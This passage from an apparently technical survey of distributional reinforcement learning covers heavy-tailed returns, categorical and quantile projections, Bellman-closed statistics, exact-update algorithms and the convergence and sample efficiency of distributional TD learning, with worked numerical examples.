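The paper's use of that theorem has a small gap. One of the theorem's conditions is that E|**J**|^α is below 1, where |**J**| is the largest factor by which **J** can stretch a vector. The paper uses Euclidean length and takes |**J**| to be γ, but this is wrong when two states have the same next state. For example, if both rows of **J** are (0, 0.9), then **J** turns (0, 1) into (0.9, 0.9), whose length is 1.27. In the two-state example with α = 2, the average of |**J**|² is 1.215, so the condition fails. The conclusion is still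 correct, because Hult and Samorodnitsky's theorem requires only that the products of matrices shrink fast enough for certain sums to be finite, and a product of t of these matrices stretches a vector by at most √d × γᵗ.

In the general theory, the matrix can shrink vectors on some steps and stretch them on others. The influence of the starting vector dies out if the top Lyapunov exponent is negative. This exponent is the long-run growth per step of the logarithm of the matrix product's size, and it is usually hard to compute. Here the product's size after t steps always lies between γᵗ and √d × γᵗ, so the exponent is log γ for every coupling, or about −0.105 when γ = 0.9.

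Some general theorems also assume irreducibility, which means that no smaller flat set (a point, a line, a plane and so on) is certain to be mapped into itself by **x** → **Jx** + **R**. This excludes degenerate equations such as X =ᵈ 2X − 1. Reinforcement learning problems often violate the assumption. For example, the return of a broken machine is always 0, so the vectors whose entry for the broken state is 0 form such a set. The assumption is unnecessary when γ is a constant below 1, because the starting vector's influence then dies out on every path.

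### Power tails from random discount factors

With a constant discount factor, the return can have a power-law tail only if the reward does. This is no longer true if the discount factor is random and sometimes exceeds 1. Kevei (2015), in *A note on the Kesten-Grincevičius-Goldie theorem*, reviews the tails of solutions to the perpetuity equation X =ᵈ AX + B, where A ≥ 0 is the random discount factor and B is the payment.

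Suppose X has a tail of Cx^(−κ) and B has a lighter tail. When X is very large, B hardly matters, so the tails of X and AX must agree. The tail of AX is E[A^κ] × Cx^(−κ), so E[A^κ] must be 1. Kesten proved in 1973 that this condition is also enough for a power tail with index κ, provided that E[A^κ log⁺A] and E|B|^κ are finite, the values of log A do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid, and no constant solves the equation. Goldie later simplified the proof in one dimension.

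The example with a constant reward of 1 and a discount of ½ or 3/2 with equal probability satisfies these conditions with κ = 1, since the average discount is 1. Goldie's formula for the constant gives P(X > x) ≈ 7.6/x for large x, so about one return in 130 exceeds 1,000 even though every reward is 1. Large returns come from runs of large discount factors. Ten factors of 3/2 in a row have probability 1/1,024 and multiply the return that follows by about 58.

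The return can have a power tail even when the discount A is less than 1 on average. If A is 0.5 or 1.2 with equal probability, its average is 0.85 and the expected return is finite, but E[A^κ] = 1 has the solution κ ≈ 3.57, so the return has a power tail with that index. An analyst who replaced A with its average would wrongly conclude that the return is bounded.

A constant A = γ < 1 cannot produce a power tail in this way, because γ^κ is below 1 for every κ > 0. More generally, as Kevei recounts, Goldie and Grübel showed that when A never exceeds 1, the tail of X falls at least exponentially if the rewards B are light-tailed enough. If the rewards instead have a power tail with index α and constant c, and E[A^α] < 1, the argument about large rewards gives X a tail constant of c/(1 − E[A^α]). Grey proved that if E[A^α] < 1 and a slightly higher moment of A is finite, X has a regularly varying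 tail with index α if and only if B does. So in a problem with one state and a constant discount, a power-law return implies a power-law reward.

Kevei's own theorems cover borderline cases in which moments of A just above κ are infinite. The tail is then x^(−κ) times a slowly varying factor, such as a negative power of log x. The same techniques also apply to equations that don't involve sums. *On the stationary tail index of iterated random Lipschitz functions* (2014) reviews Goldie's general theorem, which covers equations X =ᵈ Ψ(X) for random functions Ψ that approximate multiplication by a random factor when X is large.

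*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) studies returns with several components and a discount matrix that can vary with the state and action. If every such matrix shrinks all vectors by at least a fixed factor, bounded rewards still give bounded returns. If some matrices stretch vectors, as when invested money grows, rare sequences of states could give the returns power tails even when rewards are bounded.

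### Probabilities at finite distances

The power-tail theorem describes the limit as x → ∞ and does not bound the error at any particular x. In the two-state example, every loss in state 2 is at least 1, so the total discounted loss from state 2 is at least 10. The formula 5.26/x² nevertheless gives only a 6.5% probability that it exceeds 9. At 100, the formula gives 0.053%. The losses other than the largest add about 19 on average, so replacing x by x − 19 gives a rough correction, 0.08%. At 1,000, the formula gives 5.3 in a million and the corrected version gives 5.5 in a million. The formula is therefore quite accurate here for the most extreme losses but poor for those that happen once in a hundred runs.

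The power law may also begin much further out. Suppose a single state gives an exponential reward with mean 1, except that once in a million draws the reward comes from the Pareto distribution with α = 2. The return has a power tail with index 2. But the Pareto distribution becomes the more likely source of large rewards only beyond about 20, and only a few rewards in a billion are that large. An agent that has seen a million rewards will have seen one Pareto draw on average, and three quarters of such draws are below 2, where they look like any other reward, so the agent could not learn α from this experience.

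Real losses usually have a limit, such as the total value of what an accident can destroy. If each loss is at most 10,000 and γ = 0.9, the return can't fall below −100,000, so it has no power tail. This bound doesn't indicate how likely any large loss is. The formula may still be a good approximation for losses between a few hundred and a few thousand, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Numerical methods such as the 2024 algorithms of Gerstenberg and colleagues can approximate the middle of the distribution. But even a guaranteed Kolmogorov error of 0.001 is too large for estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event. In a 2023 paper, they suggest setting the tails of an approximation in advance to the power law that the theorem predicts. This requires knowing α and the constants c_j and q_j. A designer may know these for insurance claims, but a learning agent has to estimate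 them from its few largest rewards.

Choosing the wrong shape for the tail can cause a much larger error than choosing the wrong constant. Suppose state 2's losses have α = 3 instead of 2, which makes their variance finite. The total discounted loss from state 2 has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 2. The power-tail formula gives a chance of about 4 in a million that the total exceeds 100. Some cost critics output a normal distribution instead. With the same mean and variance, a normal distribution gives a chance below 10⁻³⁹⁰.

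## Storing a return distribution with finitely many numbers

Repeated updates converge to the true return distributions, but exact updates soon become too large to store. In the coin-toss process with γ = ½, the number of possible returns doubles at each update, so an initial guess with a single value grows to more than a billion values after 30 updates. Gerstenberg and colleagues (2024) give the general rule that an update can multiply the number of support points (values with positive probability) by the number of actions, times the number of states, times the number of values a reward can take. With two actions, three states and two reward values, this factor can be up to 12, so ten updates can produce 62 billion points for each state.

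With continuous rewards, even one update produces a distribution that no longer consists of finitely many points. If the initial guess consists of finitely many points z, the first update is easy to calculate, because the cdf of the updated distribution at x is a weighted sum over those points of the reward's cdf at x − γz. The same formula does not work for the second update, which no longer starts from finitely many points.

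### Projected updates

A projection Π replaces a distribution with a nearby one that we can describe with finitely many numbers. A projected update applies the distributional Bellman operator T and then Π. The true return distributions are a fixed point of T, but Π changes them unless they already have the required form. So if repeated projected updates converge, they usually converge to a fixed point of ΠT that differs from the true return distributions.

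Suppose that T shrinks some distance d by a factor of c < 1 and that Π never increases the distance between two distributions. Then ΠT also shrinks distances by c, so it has at most one fixed point. Call this η̂, and write η* for the true return distributions. Since η̂ = ΠTη̂ and η* = Tη*, the triangle inequality gives

d(η̂, η*) ≤ d(ΠTη̂, ΠTη*) + d(Πη*, η*) ≤ c·d(η̂, η*) + d(Πη*, η*),

and therefore d(η̂, η*) ≤ d(Πη*, η*)/(1 − c). The last distance is the error from projecting the true distributions once. If c = 0.99, the fixed point can be up to 100 times further from the truth than that, because each update inherits errors from the next states and adds its own.

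### The categorical form

The categorical form fixes a grid of returns z₁ < … < z_K and stores a probability for each. C51 uses this form with 51 grid points. After an update, the points r + γz usually fall between grid points, so a projection splits the probability at each such point y between its two neighbours. The lower neighbour z_i receives the share (z_{i+1} − y)/(z_{i+1} − z_i) and the upper one receives the rest. This keeps the mean unchanged. Bellemare and colleagues introduced the rule as a heuristic, and Rowland and colleagues later showed that it gives the closest distribution on the grid in Cramér distance.

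Take the coin-toss process with γ = ½, the grid 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and an initial guess of exactly 1.

1. The first update halves the return to 0.5 and adds 0 or 1. This gives 0.5 and 1.5 with probability ½ each. Both are on the grid, so the projection does nothing.
2. The second update gives 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 with probability ¼ each. Each lies halfway between two grid points, so each neighbour receives 1/8.
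3. Adding up the shares gives the probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8.

The mean is still 1, but the projection has raised the variance from 0.3125 to 0.375. Another projected update gives the same five probabilities, so this distribution is the fixed point of ΠT. The true return has a variance of 1/3.

Since ΠT is a √γ-contraction in the maximum Cramér distance, it has exactly one categorical fixed point. If the true returns lie within the grid, Rowland and colleagues bound the squared Cramér distance from this fixed point to the true return distributions by Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest gap between neighbouring grid points. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) uses the same result to show that adding grid points can bring the fixed point as close to the true distributions as we like. The bound can be very loose. In the coin example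 it is 1, while the actual squared distance is about 0.01. With 51 points from −10 to 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40, which is uninformative because the squared distance between any two distributions on that range is at most 20.

However, the extra variance can be large in practice. Splitting a point adds up to Δ²/4 to the variance, and the variance recursion carries this back through earlier states with a factor of γ² per step, so the total excess can reach Δ²/(4(1 − γ²)). Suppose an agent alternates between two states with deterministic rewards of 0.2 and −0.2, on the same 51-point grid with γ = 0.99. The return from each state is fixed, at about 0.1 for one and −0.1 for the other. But almost every updated point falls near the middle of a gap between grid points, and the categorical fixed point has a standard deviation of about 1.4. An agent that avoids variance could therefore avoid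 an action that has no risk. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* also reports overestimated variance in a chain of states with γ = 0.9.

### Losses beyond the end of the grid

The projection moves any return below z₁ to z₁ and any return above z_K to z_K. This is called clipping, and it can hide how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose the grid runs from −10 to 10 and an action has a return of −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Clipping changes the −100 to −10, so the stored distribution is the same as for an action that loses 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise.

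Clipping also changes the mean, here from −1 to −0.1. An agent that compares means would wrongly prefer this action to one with a guaranteed return of −0.5. A categorical critic for costs has the same problem at the upper end of the grid.

If true returns fall outside the grid with probability at most q, and by at most δ, Rowland and colleagues bound the squared Cramér distance by (Δ + 2q²δ)/(1 − γ). In the example, q is 0.01 and δ is 90, so clipping adds only 0.018 to the gap Δ of 0.4. Because q is squared, even large losses add little to the bound if they are rare enough. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the clipped and unclipped distributions is 0.9, which equals the error in the mean. A small Cramér error is therefore weak evidence that a critic has learned rare disasters. If returns have a power-law tail, every finite grid clips some of them.

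### The quantile form

The quantile form fixes the probabilities and adjusts the points. It stores m points with probability 1/m each, usually at the quantile levels 1/(2m), 3/(2m), …, (2m − 1)/(2m), which are the midpoints of m equal slices of probability. No other choice of m equally likely points is closer to the original distribution in 1-Wasserstein distance. The designer does not have to choose a range of returns in advance, and the points are denser where returns are more common.

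For this form, Dabney and colleagues proved in 2017 that projected updates are a γ-contraction in W_∞, the largest gap between two quantile functions. If two quantile functions differ by at most ε at every level, they differ by at most ε at the m stored levels, so the projection cannot increase W_∞. It can increase W₁, however. With m = 1, the only stored number is the median. If one coin gives 1 with probability 0.49 and another gives 1 with probability 0.51, and both otherwise give 0, their W₁ distance is 0.02. Their medians are 0 and 1, so the projection increases that distance to 1.

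Quantile points can miss extremes. The outermost levels are 1/(2m) and 1 − 1/(2m), so the projection does not depend on how far the distribution extends beyond them. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability x⁻² for x ≥ 1. Its CVaR at tail fraction 0.05 is 8.9. With 20 points, only one lies in this tail, and it gives an estimate of 6.3. With 200 points, the estimate is 8.1.

Repeated updates can make this much worse. Suppose an agent passes through ten states in a row. In each one, it has a 4% chance of an accident that gives a reward of -100 and ends the run, and all other rewards are 0. With ten quantile points, the lowest level is 0.05, so in the last state all ten points are 0. The update for the state before it includes only that state's own 4% risk, so its ten points are 0 too, and the same happens in every earlier state. The true probability of an accident from the first state is 34%,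 but the stored distribution assigns it a probability of 0. With 20 points, the same procedure overestimates it at 40%.

The categorical form would keep both the 34% and the mean if its grid covered the losses. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* proves that categorical updates learn expected returns exactly, as long as no return is clipped to the ends of the grid, while quantile updates in general do not.

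That paper also bounds the errors of both forms for rewards of at most R in size. With K evenly spaced grid points covering all possible returns, the average error in the stored cumulative probabilities is at most

γ / (2(1 − γ)(K − 1)).

With K quantile points, the average error in the stored quantiles is at most

2R(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)²K).

The first error is a probability and the second is a return, so comparing them requires multiplying the first by the width of the grid, 2R/(1 − γ). Both bounds then fall like 1/K and grow roughly like 1/(1 − γ)², so going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 requires about 100 times as many points for the same guaranteed error. Both errors are averages over the stored numbers, so a few of those numbers, such as the ones in a tail, can be badly wrong even when the average error is small.

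### Which statistics can be updated exactly

We can update some summaries of a distribution exactly, without projection. These include the mean alone and, as Sobel showed, the mean and variance together. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* calls a set of statistics Bellman closed if we can compute its values at a state from the rewards, γ and its values at the next states, using the same formula for every decision process.

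Rowland and his co-authors proved in that 2019 paper that if a finite set of statistics of the form E[h(G)], where each h is a fixed function, is Bellman closed, then it contains the same information as the first L moments for some L. An update replaces h(x) with h(r + γx), so the collection of functions available from the stored statistics, including their weighted sums, must stay the same when we shift or rescale x. By a 1970 theorem of Engert, the shift requirement leaves only combinations of polynomials and exponentials. Rescaling then rules out the exponentials, because it turns e^(ax) into e^(aγx), then e^(aγ²x), and so on without end. Without discounting there is no rescaling, and a single exponential moment is Bellman closed.

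Quantiles fail because the median of a mixture depends on more than the medians of its parts. Suppose the next state is A or B with equal probability, with no immediate reward and no discounting. If A always returns 0, and B returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the medians are 0 and 10. The mixture is 0 with probability 0.7, so its median is 0. If instead A returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, and B always returns 10, the medians are still 0 and 10. But the mixture is now 10 with probability 0.7, so its median is 10.

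Storing more statistics would not solve the problem. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that no finite set of statistics that includes quantiles is Bellman closed. It also points out that the largest and smallest possible returns are Bellman closed. This does not contradict the 2019 theorem, because neither has the form E[h(G)]. But an agent cannot estimate these extremes without bias from sampled next states.

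Moments alone do not directly give a quantile or a CVaR, and for heavy-tailed returns the higher moments are infinite. Even with bounded rewards, moments can quickly become too large to work with easily as their order increases. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the tenth moment can be as large as 10²⁰.

An algorithm that stores expectiles can lose the spread of the return distribution if it treats them as possible returns. Expectiles minimise an asymmetric squared error, and they generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. For a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, the expectiles at levels ¼ and ¾ are 0.25 and 0.75. If the algorithm treats these two numbers as equally likely returns, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. Each further update divides the variance by four, even without discounting, so the distribution shrinks towards a point.

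To avoid this, *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* adds an imputation step, which finds a distribution with the stored expectiles before updating it. In a 15-state chain, the errors stayed low with this step but otherwise grew with the distance from the goal and the number of expectiles. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that imputation requires solving computationally demanding nonlinear equations and that a finite set of expectiles is still not Bellman closed in general.

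### Gaussians, mean embeddings and characteristic functions

A Gaussian is specified by its mean and variance, and because these are Bellman closed, projecting onto Gaussians at every step causes no error in the mean or variance. The shape of the distribution can still be wrong. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 each hour, every return lies between 1 and 10, but the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance puts about 6% of its probability below 1 and 4% above 10. Mixtures of several Gaussians are more flexible, but the number of components multiplies at each update, as the number of support points does.

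A mean embedding stores the expectations of K chosen functions of the return, E[φ₁(G)], …, E[φ_K(G)]. To update them, we approximate each φ_k(r + γx) by a weighted sum of φ₁(x), …, φ_K(x). The weights depend only on r and γ, so the update is a matrix multiplication. The categorical form is an example, since Rowland and colleagues show that the probability stored at each grid point is the expectation of a triangular function centred there. Smoother functions can reduce the approximation error, but recovering a CVaR from the stored expectations may take an extra calculation. Another approach stores a set of sampled returns and compares it with the updated set using maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between their mean embeddings. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* points out that such methods never have to turn statistics back into samples.

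The characteristic function of a return is φ(t) = E[e^(itG)], where i is the imaginary unit. It determines the whole distribution and exists even for Cauchy returns. For the coin-toss process the distributional Bellman equation becomes

φ(t) = ½(1 + e^(it)) φ(t/2).

In general, the value of φ at t depends on the next states' values at γt. If we store the values at t, γt, γ²t, ..., γᴷt, only the last depends on values we haven't stored, those at γᴷ⁺¹t. When K is large, this point is close to 0, and since φ(0) = 1, we can use 1 for the missing values. This is equivalent to ignoring all rewards after the first K + 1. The difficult part is turning a finite list of values back into probabilities, especially in the tails.

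### Letting the number of points grow

With a fixed number of points, the projection error persists, so Gerstenberg and colleagues (2024) increase the number of points with each update. Their algorithms are for small problems with a fixed policy, known transition probabilities, and reward distributions whose cdfs and quantiles are easy to compute. The rewards can be continuous, unbounded and heavy-tailed.

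Let e_k be the error after k updates and b_k the error added by the k-th projection, both in W₁ (maximum over states). Then

e_k ≤ b_k + γe_{k−1}.

Later updates shrink the early projection errors, so the first few projections can be coarse. This argument does not require the projection to be a non-expansion, so it also applies to the quantile form in W₁. If every b_k is at most b, the total error can remain as large as b/(1 − γ). If b_k instead shrinks like θᵏ for some θ between γ and 1, so does the total error.

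Gerstenberg and colleagues recommend setting θ = (1 + γ)/2 and using θ⁻ᵏ points, rounded up, for each state at update k. For γ = 0.7, θ is 0.85 and update 54 uses 6,478 points for each state. The total number of points over all updates is only about 6.7 times the final number, so most of the computation happens in the last few updates.

Finding exact quantiles of the updated distribution is difficult when rewards are continuous. The algorithms avoid this by cutting the number line into cells and moving all the probability in each cell to one point. For this they only need the updated cdf at the cell borders, which the formula for continuous rewards gives exactly. The three main versions choose the cells differently:

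- The plain version spaces the points evenly over an interval that the user specifies, and which can widen with each update.
- The adaptive version calculates the interval. If a reward is at most x with probability √u and the discounted later return is at most y with probability √u, then their sum is at most x + y with probability at least u, because the two are independent. Applying this at both ends, and to every possible action and next state, gives an interval that contains as much of the probability as desired.
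- The quantile-spline version starts from the same interval and calculates the updated cdf at evenly spaced positions, about a quarter as many as there are points. It connects these values with straight lines, reads off approximate quantiles and uses them to place the cells. It then calculates the probability of each cell from the true updated cdf, so an inaccurate quantile gives a badly placed cell but not a wrong probability.

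The paper bounds the running time of the plain version when the rewards have a finite p-th moment for some p > 1. If the interval and number of points grow at suitable exponential rates, the time needed to reach a W₁ error of ε grows at most like ε^(−2p/(p−1)). Halving ε multiplies this bound by 16 when p = 2, and the factor falls towards 4 as p increases. The bound is larger for heavier tails because they require a wider interval and more points to fill it. The paper has no comparable guarantee for the quantile-spline version.

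### The comparison with Monte Carlo

Gerstenberg and colleagues tested the adaptive and quantile-spline versions on a cycle of three states with γ = 0.7. The rewards were normal in one test and Cauchy in the other, so the true return distributions were known exactly. Each algorithm had 45 seconds on a standard notebook computer. They were compared with Monte Carlo, which simulates 30 steps many times and adds up the discounted rewards. A second Monte Carlo run had no time limit and stored as many numbers as the adaptive algorithm. The table gives the largest Kolmogorov distance from the true distribution over the three states.

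| Method | Time in seconds (normal / Cauchy) | Error, normal rewards | Error, Cauchy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 40 / 37 | 0.0003 | 0.2317 |
| Quantile-spline | 34 / 35 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| Monte Carlo, 45 seconds | 45 / 45 | 0.0125 | 0.0138 |
| Monte Carlo, equal storage | 134 / 146 | 0.0079 | 0.0080 |

The adaptive version fails for Cauchy rewards because its interval has to reach far into the tails. Doubling the number of points also halves the probability allowed outside the interval. For a Cauchy distribution, this roughly doubles the interval's width, so the spacing between points never shrinks. The quantile-spline version can instead put most of its points in the middle of the distribution.

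The advantage over Monte Carlo is clear when storage is equal but doubtful when computation is equal. The Monte Carlo program drew fewer than half a million rewards in 45 seconds, about 10,000 a second, while a laptop can draw millions a second if the code generates them in batches. By the paper's formula for computation, the adaptive algorithm needed about 400 million evaluations of a reward cdf. Monte Carlo errors shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of simulated returns. With 400 million rewards, the expected error for normal rewards would be about 0.0004, close to the adaptive algorithm's 0.0003. A similar calculation for Cauchy rewards gives about 0.0005, better than the quantile-spline result. The test also used only one tiny problem without random transitions.

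### Approximating a density

The algorithms produce separate points, but we can still estimate a density from them. If F is the approximate cdf, the estimate at x is the probability near x divided by the length of the interval:

(F(x + δ) − F(x − δ)) / (2δ).

If the slope of the true density never exceeds C, the error in the estimated density at any x is at most the Kolmogorov distance divided by δ, plus Cδ. Reducing δ blurs the density less but magnifies the error in the cdf. For the first state in the normal test, the quantile-spline error is 0.0002 and the best δ is about 0.04, so the density error is at most 0.009, compared with a peak of 0.26 in the true density.

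This makes sense only if the return has a density. Gerstenberg and colleagues prove that it does if the agent is certain to reach a transition whose reward has a density and the expected wait is finite, because that one reward smooths out the whole sum. The return's density can still be unbounded, because discounting a reward that arrives after T steps multiplies its density by γ⁻ᵀ. If the reward's own density is bounded and its chance of arriving is a at each step, the return's density is bounded whenever 1 − a < γ.

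These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With γ = ½, the fair coin's return has a density although no single reward does. If the coin is even slightly biased, the return has no density, although its cdf is still continuous. The cdf estimates remain valid in that case, but there is no density for the density estimates to approximate.

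## Learning return distributions from sampled experience

The algorithms that Gerstenberg and colleagues compared with Monte Carlo need the transition probabilities and reward distributions. A learning agent usually knows neither. It knows only that it was in state s, received a reward r and moved to state s′. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate for s from one transition of this kind. For expected returns, the update is

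v(s) ← v(s) + h[r + γv(s′) − v(s)],

where the step size h is a small positive number. The agent moves only part of the way to the target, r + γv(s′), because another visit to s might produce a different reward and next state. Distributional TD learning does the same with a stored distribution in place of v(s).

### One transition, two representations

The coin-toss process has only one state, so s and s′ are the same. Suppose γ = ½, the latest toss gave a reward of 1, and h = 0.1.

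The categorical update mixes the current estimate with a projected target:

η(s) ← (1 − h)η(s) + hΠf_r(η(s′)).

Here f_r multiplies every return by γ and adds r, and Π splits the probability at each resulting point between its neighbours on the grid. Suppose the grid is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, and each point currently has probability 0.2.

1. Scaling and shifting moves the five points to 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.
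2. The projection splits 1.25 and 1.75 evenly between their neighbours. The target probabilities are then 0, 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.
3. Mixing 90% of the old estimate with 10% of the target gives 0.18, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.21.

The quantile update stores m estimates θ₁(s), …, θ_m(s) for the levels τ₁, …, τ_m and changes each of them by

θ_i(s) ← θ_i(s) + h[τ_i − (share of the m targets r + γθ_j(s′) that lie below θ_i(s))].

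With m = 2 the levels are 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the current estimates are 0.5 and 1.5 and the toss gives 1, so the targets are 1.25 and 1.75. Neither target lies below 0.5, so the first estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.25 to 0.525. Half of the targets lie below 1.5, so the second estimate rises by 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.5) to 1.525. If the toss had given 0, both estimates would have fallen by 0.025. The changes cancel on average because 0.5 and 1.5 are the true quantiles of the uniform distribution on [0, 2].

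The quantile update depends only on which targets are below the estimate, not on how far away they are. A reward of a million would raise the two estimates by 0.025 and 0.075, while the ordinary TD estimate v would rise by about 100,000.

### Why samples give biased Wasserstein gradients

Bellemare and colleagues found that training a network to minimise the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and the target does not work when the agent learns from sample transitions, even though the distributional Bellman operator is a contraction in that distance.

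Suppose a return is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the network predicts 1 with probability p. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is |p − 0.7|, which is smallest at p = 0.7. But the agent sees one return at a time. Its distance from the prediction is 1 − p if the return is 1, and p if it is 0. The average of these sampled distances is

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

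which is smallest at p = 1. At p = 0.9 the true distance would push p down, while the sampled distances push it up on average. More generally, the distance between a prediction and a single observed return y is the average of |X − y|, where X is drawn from the prediction. Averaged over many observed returns, this is smallest when the prediction puts all its probability on the median. An agent that minimised it would learn one number and lose the spread.

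C51 uses cross-entropy instead. If the target has probabilities q_k and the prediction has probabilities p_k on the same grid, the loss is −Σ_k q_k log p_k. The loss is linear in the target probabilities, so its average over sampled targets equals the loss for the average target. In the example, the average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Cross-entropy needs both distributions on the same points, so C51 projects the target onto the grid before computing the loss.

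Quantile methods use a loss whose average is smallest at a quantile, and *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) derives the quantile update from it. For an estimate v of the τ-quantile and an observed return y, the loss is τ(y − v) if y is at least v, and (1 − τ)(v − y) otherwise. A gradient descent step therefore raises v in proportion to τ in the first case and lowers it in proportion to 1 − τ in the second. The average step is proportional to τ − F(v), where F is the cdf of the return, so it is zero when v is the τ-quantile. Replacing y by r + γθ_j(s′) and averaging over j gives the update above. The m equally likely points closest in 1-Wasserstein distance are these quantiles, so the agent can find them without computing that distance from samples.

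Both losses give unbiased gradients when the target distribution is fixed. But the targets here contain the agent's own estimates for s′, which change as it learns, so convergence must be proved separately.

### Convergence to the projected fixed point

Rowland and colleagues proved in 2018 that the categorical mixture update converges with probability 1 to the fixed point of the projected update ΠT. The step sizes for each state and action must have an infinite sum, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The proof uses the fact that ΠT preserves order. If one estimate gives the return at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold as another estimate does, this is still true after both are updated. The theorem does not cover the gradient steps that C51 takes on the cross-entropy loss, and the 2018 paper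 left open whether they converge.

The quantile update is harder to analyse because its average step does not approximate a contraction. Rowland and colleagues nevertheless proved that it converges with probability 1. Their proof needs weaker conditions on the rewards than the usual proofs for ordinary TD, because no single reward can cause a large step. However, the update may converge to a set of fixed points instead of a single one.

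The coin-toss process shows how this happens. If the two estimates are 0.1 and 1.1, the four possible targets are 0.05, 0.55, 1.05 and 1.55. One target is below 0.1 and three are below 1.1, so the average update is zero. It is also zero at 0.9 and 1.9, and at many pairs in between, because there are gaps between the targets and a quantile estimate can be anywhere in a gap. The first pair has a mean of 0.6 and the second has a mean of 1.4, while the true mean is 1.

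More quantiles make the gaps matter less. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, bound the error in the mean at any fixed point by

(R_max − R_min) / (2m(1 − γ)²)

when all rewards lie between R_min and R_max. In the coin-toss process, this is 1 with two quantiles and 0.016 with 128. With γ = 0.99 and the same rewards, the bound for 128 quantiles is 39, on a scale where returns can reach 100. The guarantee is then too weak to be of much use, though the actual error may be far smaller.

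Without the projection, an agent's estimates can converge to the true return distributions. *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* studies the mixture update without Π along a single run, in a finite chain that keeps returning to every state and does not move in a fixed cycle. The error of the average estimate over T steps shrinks like 1/√T and is approximately normal. To measure the uncertainty, the agent runs extra copies of the algorithm on the same data, multiplying each step size by 0 or 2 at random. The spread between the copies gives confidence intervals for the variance, CVaR or quantiles of the true return. But without a projection the number of stored points can again double at every step, so the method is mainly a theoretical benchmark.

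### Sample size and confidence intervals

Learning the whole return distribution need not take more data than learning its mean. *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning* shows that, up to logarithmic factors, about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) sampled transitions per state are enough for a 1-Wasserstein error of ε. This holds both without projection and with the categorical form, if its grid is fine enough. The best possible guarantee for expected returns depends on ε and γ in the same way. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 still requires a thousand times as many transitions.

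Comparable results for quantiles appeared only in 2026, in Cheng, Peng and Zhang's *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They first estimate the transition probabilities and reward distributions from n samples of every state–action pair, then solve the projected equation for the estimated process. The largest error in any of the m quantiles is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of quantiles requires about twice as much data for the same guarantee.

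The factor √m comes from judging the estimate by its worst quantile. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study the same estimator in other Wasserstein distances. If the reward densities stay above a positive level, the error is of order 1/√n for every m, even for the worst quantile. If the densities fall to zero at the ends of the reward range, extreme quantiles are harder to estimate because few samples land near them. But each quantile has a weight of only 1/m, so the error in W_p is still of order 1/√n for p up to 2. For larger p, the bound grows like m^(1/2 − 1/p), and they give an example where this growth is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. With 100 quantiles, this factor is about 3 for p = 4 and 10 for p = ∞.

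These two papers concern an agent that estimates a model of the environment. For the quantile TD update itself, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove how the error depends on the step size when every round samples one transition from each state:

- With a constant step size h, the agent quickly forgets its starting point, but the error then levels off at around √h.
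- With steps proportional to t^(−a), for a between 0 and 1, the error after T rounds is of order T^(−a/2).
- With steps of c/(t + t₀), it can be of order √(m/T), which matches the first result for the model-based estimator.

The fastest rate is difficult to achieve in practice because the constant c has to grow in proportion to m/(1 − γ) and depends on how steep the cdfs of the targets are near the unknown quantiles. All three guarantees hold only after a burn-in period. The pull towards an extreme quantile, such as the 1% quantile, is weak, but its estimate also fluctuates less than the median's because most samples move it only slightly, which helps the proof.

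Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, construct two kinds of confidence interval. The simpler kind uses the history of the quantile TD estimates. Its length shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, and its coverage is correct in the limit of large T, provided that the analyst chose T in advance rather than stopping when the interval looked favourable. The second kind is valid at all times simultaneously, for any amount of data, and its length shrinks like √(log log T / T). The extra factor of √(log log T) is only about 1.6 at a million steps, ignoring constants, and they prove that no interval with this stronger guarantee can shrink at a faster rate.

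The 2026 quantile results assume rewards between 0 and 1 with smooth enough densities, which excludes coin tosses and the whole-number rewards of many games. They also measure error from the projected fixed point, not from the true return distribution. In the earlier example of ten successive 4% accident risks, the projected fixed point with ten quantile points assigns zero probability to an accident. Smoothing the rewards slightly would not change this much. A narrow, valid confidence interval around the lowest quantile would therefore miss the risk, and more data would only narrow the interval further.

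### C51, QR-DQN and IQN on Atari

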